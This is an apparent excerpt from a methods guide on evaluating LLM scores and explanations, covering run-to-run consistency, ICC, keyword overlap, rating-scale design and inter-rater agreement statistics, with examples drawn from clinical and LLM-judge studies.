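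In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) put 79 questions to three chatbots five times each to test whether a patient would get the same understanding from each answer. Two thoracic surgeons read each set of five answers together. A chatbot counted as consistent on a question only if all five answers were clinically equivalent. ChatGPT and Gemini were consistent on 96.2% of the questions and Claude on 88.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

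The study had surgeons judge whether answers were equivalent instead of using automatic measures of text similarity, because differently worded answers can give the same advice and a small change in wording can matter a great deal to a patient. This is a sound reason to use experts. But the surgeons decided jointly, so the study does not measure how often two experts would agree about equivalence.

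A rule that all runs must agree also becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. Suppose each later answer has a 3% chance of differing from the first. About 89% of questions would pass with five runs, but only 76% with ten. Evaluators can't compare pass rates between studies that used different numbers of runs.

Pavone, Innocenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Large Language Models on European Guidelines*, used "consistency" for a different measure. They asked three chatbots 50 questions about cervical cancer, each question twice, and specialists graded every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy. A chatbot counted as consistent on a question if both its answers got the same grade. ChatGPT 4.0 was consistent on 76% of the questions, DeepSeek R1 on 74% and Gemini 2.0 on 56%.

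The consistency rates show how steady the quality was, but not whether the advice stayed the same. Two answers that recommend different wrong treatments could both get a 1 and pass as consistent, while two with the same advice could fail because one was more complete.

### Measuring agreement between scores

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual measure for repeated numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, such as accounts, instead of differences between runs. If σ_b is the standard deviation between items and σ_w the standard deviation between runs of the same item, then

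ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

The same amount of run noise can produce very different values.

| Standard deviation between items | Standard deviation between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 / 17 = 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

In both rows, two runs on the same account would differ by about 1.1 points on average if the noise follows a normal curve. The first set of accounts just has a wider range of anxiety. Testing a model on people with similar scores will therefore give a low ICC even if the model is as steady as before.

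*Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-5.4 answered 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections twice, and two specialists rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Most of the answers got the top mark, so there was almost no difference between questions to detect. This could explain why the ICC between the first and second answers was -0.05, which would otherwise suggest complete unreliability. The researchers note that they can't separate this effect from real instability with only two answers per question. Reporting the average difference in points alongside the ICC makes such results easier to interpret.

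The ICC also has several versions, and the choice of version can hide problems. One version ignores any shift that affects all accounts equally. If a second run scored everyone two points higher, this ICC would still be a perfect 1, even though some speakers would move into the clinical range. Another version measures the reliability of the average of several runs. The same choices arise when comparing human raters instead of runs.

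Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, used the version of the ICC for averages. In five runs each, four models scored 122 case summaries by medical students. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.88 when the prompt contained no examples, but its exact agreement between runs, corrected for chance, was only 0.32. An ICC of 0.88 for the average of five runs corresponds to about 0.59 for a single run, which is the relevant figure if students will receive a score from just one run.

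A simpler measure is the share of items with the same score on every run. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* describes 1,019 judgements of whether flaws in a study could have distorted its results. GPT-5-mini gave the same rating on all five runs in 62% of cases, and its ratings leaned in the same direction in 90%. The share of identical ratings ranged from 32% to 90% depending on the kind of flaw. Exact agreement also depends on how many ratings the scale offers and how difficult the question is.

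*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found similarly large differences between models and tasks. Three open models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with the articles. Across three runs with nothing changed, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When the models chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Using up to ten runs gave much the same estimates, so three runs of many items are probably more informative than ten runs of a few.

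### Measuring overlap between keywords and explanations

For keywords, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of keywords that two lists share by the number of different keywords in the two lists combined. Suppose two runs on another account produce these lists:

- Run 1: "worried", "tired", "nervous", "alone", "can't sleep"
- Run 2: "worried", "tired", "nervous", "lonely", "headaches"

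The lists share three of seven distinct keywords, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If the evaluator treats "alone" and "lonely" as the same keyword, the overlap rises to 4/6, or 0.67, even though the model's output hasn't changed. Evaluators should write down their merging rules before they see the results, and should check the context, because someone who says "I live alone and I like it" is not lonely.

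The length of the lists also affects the overlap. If one run cites five keywords and another cites ten, the overlap can't exceed 0.5, even when the longer list contains every keyword in the shorter one. Some overlap would also occur by chance. If an account contained 20 phrases worth citing and each run picked five at random, the average overlap would be about 0.15.

Two runs may cite exactly the same keywords but reason differently. One run might cite "not every night" to show that the anxiety is mild, and another might cite it to show that the speaker has trouble sleeping. Raters using the comparison form would notice this difference, but a program that compares only the keyword lists would not detect it.

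Researchers often compare whole explanations by the similarity of their embeddings. Siebers and Frantz (2026) used this method in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* to compare answers to questions about a published simulation study. Across four models, the average similarity was 0.67 for questions about what the study did and 0.47 for questions about why. The gap between the two kinds of question was almost the same when one of the models, DeepSeek, answered the questions eight times.

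An explanation of a score answers a "why" question, so we should expect it to vary more than a plain summary of the account. But the test used only one study, and the researchers caution that low similarity does not necessarily mean disagreement. "Why" questions may allow more valid answers.

### The HADS study

Loweimi and colleagues measured how consistent both scores and keywords were in their study of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS). They ran each of three small open models three times on transcripts from 111 speakers (median age 62).

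The models worked from four versions of every transcript. A person typed one, and three sizes of the speech recognition program Whisper produced the others, with errors in about 9% to 10% of the words. The ICCs below cover all four versions, but the keyword figures cover only the human transcripts.

| Model | ICC for scores | Anxiety keywords found in the transcript | Depression keywords found in the transcript | Overlap of depression keywords between runs |
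|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.947 to 0.964 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.890 to 0.925 | 93.0% | 94.3% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 to 0.818 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 0.21 |

Gemma and Phi-4 gave consistent scores across runs whichever transcript they received, but Llama did not. Its ICC for anxiety fell from 0.753 with the human transcripts to 0.358 with those from the smallest version of Whisper. Loweimi and colleagues think that transcription errors amplified the randomness in Llama's output. That is plausible, but a narrower range of scores would also lower the ICC, so it would help to know the average difference between runs.

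Keywords were less stable than scores. For anxiety, the keyword overlap between runs of the same model ranged from 0.41 to 0.67. Phi-4's runs agreed closely on how depressed a speaker was, but their keywords had an overlap of 0.38, which means that two lists of five would typically share fewer than three. Most of the keywords occurred in the transcripts, but that doesn't show whether they supported the scores.

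Keywords from different models overlapped even less. Phi-4 and Gemma ranked the speakers similarly when they used the human transcripts, with correlations of 0.87 for anxiety and 0.84 for depression. But the average keyword overlap between models was only 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions agree much more than their reasons for them do, and that presenting one model's keywords as the reason for a score overstates how certain that reason is.

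The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap is hard to judge. A correlation of 0.87 and an overlap of 0.25 are on different scales, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The overlap is also lower when models use different words for the same idea, such as "alone" and "lonely". It is fairer to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between runs of a single model. For depression, Llama's runs overlapped by only 0.21, so its low overlap with the other models is partly chance variation.

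Loweimi and colleagues recommend treating only keywords that recur across runs or models as robust evidence. Recurrence can help filter out accidental choices, but not errors that the models share. One example from their own data is the hesitation "erm", which Phi-4 seems to have overrated and which was prominent in the anxiety keywords of all three models.

### The Stability Trap

A model can also give the same verdict on nearly every run but justify it differently. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this on performance reviews and career statements that four models had written for invented employees. The same four models then judged the texts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text stayed within its word limit, and justifying each answer. Each judge assessed every text 90 times at temperature zero.

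For each type of question, the judges gave the same verdict in more than 99% of runs. Shergadwala measured how stable their reasons were by extracting the main evidence from each justification, grouping justifications with nearly identical evidence, and calculating the share of runs in the largest group.

| What the judge had to check | Runs in the largest group of reasons |
|---|---|
| A performance review has at most 200 words | 19% |
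| A career statement is within its word limit | 30% |
| A career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| A performance review avoids absolute terms | 47% |
| A career statement includes at least two of the listed skills | 92% |
| A performance review includes a specific phrase about growth | 99% |

The low figures include two kinds of difference between runs. When a judge counts 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, the reasons conflict, because a text has only one length. But when it calls a statement action-oriented because of the word "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, both reasons may be good. In both cases, Shergadwala's method puts the two reasons in different groups, so 35% does not mean that the judges were wrong about the remaining 65%. Human raters would need to separate conflicting reasons from compatible ones.

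The word counts also show why the verdicts looked so stable. Both 185 and 192 are below the limit of 200, so the verdict stays the same despite the error. With a limit of 190, the two counts would lead to opposite verdicts. A yes-or-no answer can hide a lot of variation that a numerical score would show. Shergadwala advises leaving checks such as word counts to ordinary code, which gives the same correct answer every time.

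### The Arena-Hard rerun

An average over many items can similarly hide unstable verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judges which of two answers to a question is better. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge a fixed set of answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions at a temperature of zero, then repeated the whole procedure unchanged.

The total score over three runs was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the questions changed outcome (win, tie or loss), but the total stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 questions moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

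Close decisions were the least stable. Decisions changed on a rerun for 43.4% of the questions that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins. In anxiety screening, the close decisions would be scores near the boundaries at 8 and 11, so accounts with those scores are the best candidates for extra runs.

Yorke also changed the instructions and the judge. Some verdicts would have changed on an exact repeat anyway, so Yorke subtracted that share. If D_AB is the share of verdicts that differ between setups A and B, and D_A and D_B are the shares that change when each setup is simply run again, then

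excess = D_AB − (D_A + D_B) / 2.

Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the verdicts. Exact repeats of the two setups changed 21.2% and 19.3%, so the excess over their average was 6.7 percentage points. Without the repeats, an evaluator would have thought the new instructions caused changes that were mostly due to chance. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of the verdicts, 19.0 points more than repeating GPT-4.1 did. The total moved by only 0.18 points.

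The four setups in which the judge gave only its verdict were much more repeatable. A rerun changed 2.0% to 7.0% of their outcomes, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when the judge reasoned first. But when Yorke switched the original setup to verdicts alone, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke also had no independent standard to show which verdicts were right, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to prefer a setup.

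### Why consistency is not validity

In Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama was more consistent but agreed less with the people, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. The people agreed very closely with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the gap.

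The HADS results also show almost no advantage for the more consistent model. With the human transcripts, Gemma's anxiety scores correlated at 0.476 with the speakers' questionnaires, compared with 0.451 for Llama, whose scores were much less consistent across runs. Loweimi and colleagues averaged the three runs before calculating these correlations, which helps a less consistent model more than a consistent one.

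Inconsistency between runs limits validity. If the noise in each run is independent, the correlation between one run's scores and an outside measure can't be higher than the square root of the correlation between runs. A correlation of 0.36 between runs would limit it to 0.60. A correlation of 0.95 would allow up to 0.97, but wouldn't guarantee a high value.

Lin compared several kinds of consistency with validity in the depression study. The 11 models, with different prompts and scoring methods, made 880 combinations, which Lin calls raters. Participants had filled in a questionnaire on eight symptoms before the interview, and Lin used it as the outside standard. Lin measured validity as the chance that a rater would give a higher score to a random participant above the questionnaire's screening threshold than to a random participant below it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

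Internal consistency, or how well a rater's eight symptom scores agree with one another, was high, but its correlation with validity across raters was only 0.02. Lin explains that a model can apply one general impression to all eight symptoms, whether that impression is right or wrong. Among raters that used the same model, the correlation with validity was higher, typically 0.51.

Agreement across differently worded instructions was a much better guide to validity, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters and 0.67 in a second set of 86 interviews. Agreement between sampled runs had a correlation of 0.76 with validity, though Lin calculated this agreement from the probabilities the models gave to each answer, without rerunning them. A rater whose scores change with the wording or from run to run is probably responding to something other than the participant's symptoms.

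Despite these correlations, the most consistent rater is not necessarily the best. For each model, Lin chose the setup with the most agreement across instructions. In the second set of interviews, this setup beat the model's middle-ranking setup for 9 of the 11 models, but it beat a sensible default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and numbered answers, for only 5. Checking consistency helped spot fragile setups but did not identify a clearly better one. The models wrote no explanations, so the study can't show whether stable reasons go with valid scores.

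Agreement between different models has the same limit. Lin had each of the more accurate raters select the same number of participants as probably depressed. Two raters typically disagreed with each other on 18% of the participants and with the questionnaire on 24%, so they made some of the same errors.

Averaging several runs removes some of the chance variation but none of these shared errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs raised the accuracy of Qwen3 32B on summaries from 79.4% to 80.6%. When they turned off the random choice of words, which should make every run identical, accuracy was 79.2%.

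Averaging can also produce a score that has no matching explanation. If three runs score an account 4, 8 and 9, the average is 7, but no run produced an explanation for a 7. The evaluator could instead report the middle score, 8, with the explanation and keywords from that run, and show the range from 4 to 9 beside it. The nurse would then have an explanation written for the score she sees, and a warning that another run placed the same speaker well inside the normal range.

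## Choosing the rating scale

Suppose a rater sees a score of 17 beside an explanation that describes mild anxiety. The rater could record the mismatch as a "no", as 1 out of 4, as 12 out of 100 or as a preference for a different explanation. Each format records only part of the rater's judgement.

| Format | What it detects | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether an output fails | How badly it fails | Support from one keyword for one claim; whether two runs contradict each other |
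| Three to seven points | Degrees of failure | Differences within a category | Score-explanation match; keyword support when partial support is common; how similar two runs' reasons are |
| Continuous, such as 0 to 100 | Small differences | Whether raters can really tell a 62 from a 68 | Estimating a score from its explanation |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two outputs is better | Whether either is acceptable | Choosing between two prompts or models |

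Preference does not work for run consistency, because asking which of two runs is better does not show whether they agree.

### Yes-or-no questions and short scales

A yes-or-no question works well when the judgement is narrow, and the share of "no" answers is the failure rate. In *LongEval* (2023), people agreed more about faithfulness when they gave yes-or-no answers about small units of a summary than when they rated the whole summary. But in *CQA-Eval* (2025), agreement about the relevance of clinical answers was 0.71 for whole answers and only about 0.3 for smaller units, perhaps because a sentence's relevance depends on the sentences around it.

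*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends rating scales for matters of perception and separate checks of each fact for matters such as truthfulness. By that rule, raters would use a scale to judge how convincing an explanation is and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the speaker said what the explanation reports.

An explanation can match a score more or less closely. If the score is 9, raters limited to yes or no would answer "no" both for an explanation that fits a 12 and for one that fits a 17, although the second is a much worse match. A scale with a few points can separate them.

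Research on human ratings has not settled how many points a scale should have. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews studies in which extra points improved reliability and others in which very fine scales reduced it. *GENIE* (2021) compared yes-or-no answers with five categories from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and found that both gave fairly stable results from day to day. Whether each output received one rating or several made a bigger difference than the choice of scale.

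Three levels can be enough for keyword support. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people judged whether quotations fully supported, partly supported or did not support clinical claims. They gave the same answer for 64 of 70 pairs of claim and quotation, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85. But the lowest level combined irrelevant quotations with ones that contradicted the claim, and a contradiction is a more serious fault.

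Short scales also don't record the rater's reasons. Wadhwa and colleagues describe two people who chose the same category for an answer because of different faults. A short comment with every low rating would reveal these differences.

### Continuous scales

A continuous scale lets raters record small differences, but one rater may give 60 where another gives 75. Even with a rubric, the experts in the study by Wadhwa and colleagues differed widely on major omissions, so a match rating of 68 out of 100 looks more precise than it is. Jo and colleagues found no consistent advantage in earlier research for either continuous scales or ordered categories, in reliability or validity.

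Score-blind reconstruction is different, because the rater's estimate has to be on the same scale as the model's score.

Language models used as extra raters also have trouble with fine scales. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers out of 10 but could reliably separate only three levels of quality. The project therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

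The design of the scale can also change a model's ratings. Jo and colleagues had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in length and in whether they allowed fractions or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the scale, and 29% to 40% for toxicity. Some texts would probably have moved even if the models had rated them again on the same scale, and rounding makes some changes unavoidable on a three-point scale. Even so, evaluators should give people and models the same scale and avoid comparing ratings from different scales.

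### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a scale's range affects agreement between people and models. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on three scales. The students rated each set of items on the different scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart.

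| Scale | Agreement between people and models (ICC) | Average difference between people and models, as a share of the scale | Reliability of the students' average rating (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 |

Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, but its lead over the 0-to-100 scale is small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over the 0-to-10 scale is more convincing because it appeared for all six models and in five of the six tasks. The best scale also varied by task. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-100 scale for rating the similarity of two sentences, and on the 0-to-10 scale for rating chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark.

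Raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone could give 3.7 out of 5 or 74 out of 100. All three scales were therefore continuous, with different end points, so these results do not show that fewer points are better.

The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results. The published instructions mention a 0-to-5 scale for summaries and MT-Bench and a 0-to-100 scale for moral dilemmas, although each also has a placeholder for the range in use. If raters saw this wording in every session, the instructions would have conflicted with the 0-to-10 scale in all three tasks. This conflict can't fully explain the results, since those for MT-Bench were best on the 0-to-10 scale.

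None of the tasks closely resembles rating an explanation of a score, because none involved judging whether a text justified a number. The other three tasks were judging toxicity, truthfulness and the quality of summaries. Rating summaries is the most similar, because it involves comparing a text with its source, but agreement between people and models on that task was only 0.58, 0.46 and 0.57 on the three scales. For evaluators who use only human raters, the students' own reliability is more relevant, and it hardly changed with the scale.

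### Pairwise preference

People can often say which of two explanations is better even when they would give both the same rating. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ranking summaries was more reliable than rating them on a seven-point scale when people judged coherence, but not when they judged repetition. Most summaries got the top rating for repetition, so raters had few differences to rank.

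The explanation that wins a comparison may still be bad. For example, if two explanations of a score of 17 both describe mild anxiety, the rater has to pick one even though neither matches the score.

Li, Ganti and colleagues criticise preference ratings of explanations because a win or a loss does not show what made one explanation better. To find out, they took people's choices from two public datasets, mostly on mathematical and logical questions, and scored the answers on 12 attributes, such as correctness and repetition. They then trained a program to predict the choices from those scores and measured how much each attribute contributed. Plausibility, correctness and completeness were strong predictors.

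Ranking the models separately on each attribute revealed differences that the overall ranking did not show. Claude-v1 was among the top three models overall but did badly on repetition. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than GPT-4 on arithmetic and on avoiding contradictions.

The evidence about particular attributes is fairly weak. Language models supplied most of the scores, and the human scores came from the study's three lead authors, who did not measure their agreement. On MT-Bench, which had only 80 questions, more informative answers were more likely to win according to Gemini's scores but less likely according to GPT-4o's. The main criticism does not depend on these results. An evaluator who knows only that people preferred one explanation of an anxiety score cannot tell whether it matched the score better or was just more convincingly written.

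Asking annotators specific questions can make their preferences more consistent. In *LMUnit* (2024), 15 experienced annotators compared answers to 20 queries. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.04 when they simply chose an answer and 0.52 when they first answered questions written for each query. Part of the improvement may come from telling people what to value, so the evaluator should make sure the questions cover what users need. The evaluator should also add a "neither is acceptable" option.

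### Whether to include a midpoint

A 3 on a five-point scale could mean that an explanation partly matches its score, that the rater can't tell, or that the rater wants to move on. Some designers remove the midpoint so that raters have to choose a side, as in the four-point match question for EXPERT. Others keep it because unsure raters would otherwise have to guess.

It is usually better to use an even number of points and put "can't judge" outside the scale. The evaluator can then see how often raters were unsure, and many such answers may mean that the question is unclear or needs an expert.

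Unsure answers need their own line in the results. In one of the datasets that Jo and colleagues used, people label comments "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A comment's overall score is the share of people who chose one of the two toxic labels, so "hard to say" counts the same as "not toxic". If four of ten people choose "toxic", the score is 0.4 whether the other six choose "hard to say" or "not toxic".

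A rating scale needs a midpoint when the midpoint can be the right answer. Suppose raters say whether an explanation justifies a lower score than the one given, the same score or a higher one. The middle option then means a good match, and without it, raters who see a good match would have to report a mismatch.

Negative numbers suit this kind of scale because it has two directions, but they can be misleading on a scale that runs from no support to full support. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from -5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, rather than its absence.

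### Writing anchors

Anchors describe what each point on a scale means. Labels such as "fair" and "good" leave raters to set their own standards, but an example at each level gives them something to compare each rationale with.

*Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025) used such examples for explanations of patent codes. For the digital communication code, an explanation about pharmaceutical compositions gets a 1, and one that covers only antenna structure gets a 2. An explanation that discusses signal processing but omits transmission protocols gets a 3. One about data transmission protocols and error correction gets a 5, or a 4 if it also mentions antenna design.

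*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) uses three levels of support: full, partial and none. For keyword support, the scale below adds a fourth level for weak evidence, because keyword lists often include phrases that are accurate but prove little. Raters answer the question "How well does this phrase, read in context, support the claim?"

| Rating | Anchor | Keyword | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
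| 4: full support | The phrase supports every part of the claim. | "slept badly" | The speaker had some bad nights. |
| 3: partial support | The phrase supports an important part of the claim, but another part needs more evidence. | "slept badly" | Worry made the speaker sleep badly. |
| 2: weak support | The phrase fits the claim, but the speaker could easily have said it if the claim were false. | "ring my sister" | The speaker worries about family. |
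| 1: no support | The phrase has no bearing on the claim or counts against it. | "worried about money" | The speaker worries about money. |

The scale applies only to keywords that a text search has found in the account. Raters who choose 1 should also mark whether the phrase counts against the claim. The evaluator can reasonably treat 1 and 2 as failures, but should decide this before seeing the ratings. If raters keep confusing two levels in the calibration round, the anchors need rewriting or the levels need merging.

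### Asking two things at once

In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people checked a model's scores for research reports. They gave each score and its reasoning a single rating, "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and chose "reasonable" in 97.5% of 1,270 judgements. Someone who accepted a score but thought its reasoning was poor had no accurate option, so the result can't show how often the reasoning alone was acceptable.

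A rating scale can also fail to separate different errors. *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents KARE, a system that predicts whether patients will die or return to hospital and explains each prediction. A doctor and three medical students rated 100 explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. The "consistency" question covers agreement with both the patient's data and the prediction, so an explanation can get the same low rating for contradicting either one. The table shows invented examples in which the system predicts death.

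| Explanation | Agrees with the patient's data | Agrees with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the patient's illnesses correctly and concludes that the patient will survive. | Yes | No |
| It adds a cancer that is not in the data and concludes that the patient will die. | No | Yes |

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues report that the first kind of error lowered the consistency ratings, because some explanations concluded that the patient would survive when the system had predicted death. But the ratings alone don't show how much of the reduction came from these cases and how much from misread data.

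The question is easy to split:

- Does anything in the explanation contradict the patient's data?
- Does the explanation point to death, to survival or to neither?

The evaluator can compare the second answer with the system's prediction. Someone can then fix the first explanation in the table by checking that its conclusion matches the prediction, and the second by checking its facts.

KARE's "helpfulness" question has a related problem. Its top rating requires an explanation to strongly support the correct prediction, which an explanation of a wrong prediction can hardly do. Explanations of wrong predictions got lower ratings on every question, but their lower helpfulness ratings are partly due to the question's wording.

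The clinician protocol for PIFU, the framework by Priyadarshana and colleagues, has three overlapping questions. Clinicians rate consistency (whether the clues and analysis fit the social media post), reliability (whether trustworthy evidence supports the classification) and professionalism (whether the evidence is rational from a psychological point of view). If an explanation treats one sad remark as proof of depression, a clinician could mark it down on all three. The anchors add to the overlap because the lowest level of consistency also mentions the model's output, and the professionalism anchors cover tone as well as reasoning.

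The highest level of reliability also requires the reasoning to be "fully aligned with the model's decision-making". Clinicians can't see that process, and PIFU otherwise leaves faithfulness out of their ratings. Priyadarshana and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may interpret the questions differently but have not reported any ratings yet, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The overlap would affect the final results, because PIFU uses reliability to calculate plausibility, informativeness and utility. The plausibility formula may also be wrong. If the symbol that joins the ratings means addition, two explanations with all 5s get 0.2 and two with all 1s get 1, so the worst explanations get the highest result. Reporting the original ratings would make such an error easy to notice.

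Yoo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having raters judge contradictions within an explanation separately from its match with the patent code. But they report only one correlation, 0.685, between their automatic trust score and the averaged human scores, so readers cannot tell which of the qualities the automatic score tracks.

An evaluator can check for a double question by trying to imagine an output that passes one part and fails the other. If such an output is easy to imagine, the question needs to be split.

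### What an average hides

Suppose raters give 120 match ratings to each of two models on a four-point scale, where 1 and 2 count as failures.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 3.0 | 33% |

The averages are the same, but a nurse who uses model B would see a serious mismatch in one case out of three. Evaluators should therefore report the number of ratings at each point on the scale and the failure rate with its margin of error. A standard deviation would show that B's ratings vary more, but not how many of them are failures.

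Similar numbers of 1s can also have different causes. If three people rated each of 40 explanations from model B and about 40 of the 120 ratings were 1s, all three may have rejected the same 13 or so explanations, or one strict rater may have rejected all 40. The first pattern suggests a problem with the model, and the second suggests a problem with the rater or the instructions. A table of ratings by explanation and by rater would show which pattern occurred.

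On a scale with two directions, an average can also hide errors that cancel out, as it can in score-blind reconstruction.

### Treating ordered categories as numbers

Averaging ratings assumes that the points on the scale are equally far apart. On a scale from 1 to 4, a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it.

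Averaging ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, which can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A gets all 3s and model B gets 70% 4s and 30% 1s. B has the higher average, 3.1 against 3.0. But if a 1 is worth 0 to a user, a 3 is worth 90 and a 4 is worth 100, then A is worth 90 on average and B only 70.

Other researchers defend averages. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports means and cites earlier work that considers standard statistical tests appropriate for such ratings. It quotes one article's claim that researchers can use these tests "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". That claim is too strong as a general rule, as the example of the two models shows. But an average is often a reasonable summary when one model has fewer low ratings and more high ones, because that model then has the higher average however far apart the points on the scale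 are.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the categories. The usual version treats each rating as a sign of an underlying quality and estimates from the data where one category ends and the next begins. It can also allow for strict and lenient raters. The method is harder to explain than an average, and it does not show how much worse a 1 is than a 3 for the nurse. Most evaluations of explanations should report the counts and the failure rate first. They can add an average if the comparison gives the same result under other plausible spacings of the points.

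## Measuring agreement between raters

A mismatch rate of 8% means little if another pair of raters would have found 20%. Evaluators therefore have several people rate the same outputs and report how closely their answers agree. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, distinguish agreement, which is how close the raters' answers are, from reliability, which is how well the ratings distinguish one item from another. Researchers often confuse the two. If every explanation is good and every rater says so, agreement is perfect, but the ratings don't distinguish one explanation from another. Many of the problems with the usual statistics come from this difference between agreement and reliability.

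### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 explanations matches its score. Both say yes to 45 explanations and both say no to 45. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater says no to five of them. The percentage agreement is 90%.

Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody read the explanations. Each rater said yes half the time, and two people tossing coins would agree on about half of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

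κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, the evaluator multiplies the two raters' shares of yes answers, does the same for their no answers, and adds the two products. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

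The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives as

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of categories and π_k is the average share of ratings in category k. For a yes-or-no question, this is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of yes answers. In the example it is again 0.5, so AC1 is also 0.80. AC1's estimate of chance can't exceed 0.5, while kappa's can approach 1.

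### Scales, several raters and missing ratings

On a four-point match scale, a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. One common set of weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) uses, is

w = 1 − ((a − b) / (max − min))²,

where a and b are the two ratings. On a four-point scale, raters who differ by one point get a credit of 0.89, those who differ by two get 0.56, and those who differ by three get nothing. Applying such weights to AC1 gives AC2.

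Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements directly:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked from the whole set regardless of item. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, every difference counts the same, and for numbers, the usual measure is the squared difference.

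The intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure agreement between raters as it does between repeated runs. It suits the numerical estimates in score-blind reconstruction. When different people will rate different outputs, the version that counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement is safer, because a strict rater would make the outputs they score look worse than the others.

| Measure | Type of rating | Number of raters | Missing ratings |
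|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories | Two, or the average over all pairs | Uses the pairs that exist |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes or no, unordered categories | Two | Drops the item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | Drops the item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable measure of disagreement | Two or more | Allowed if the item has at least two ratings |
| AC1 | Yes or no, unordered categories | Two or more | Allowed |
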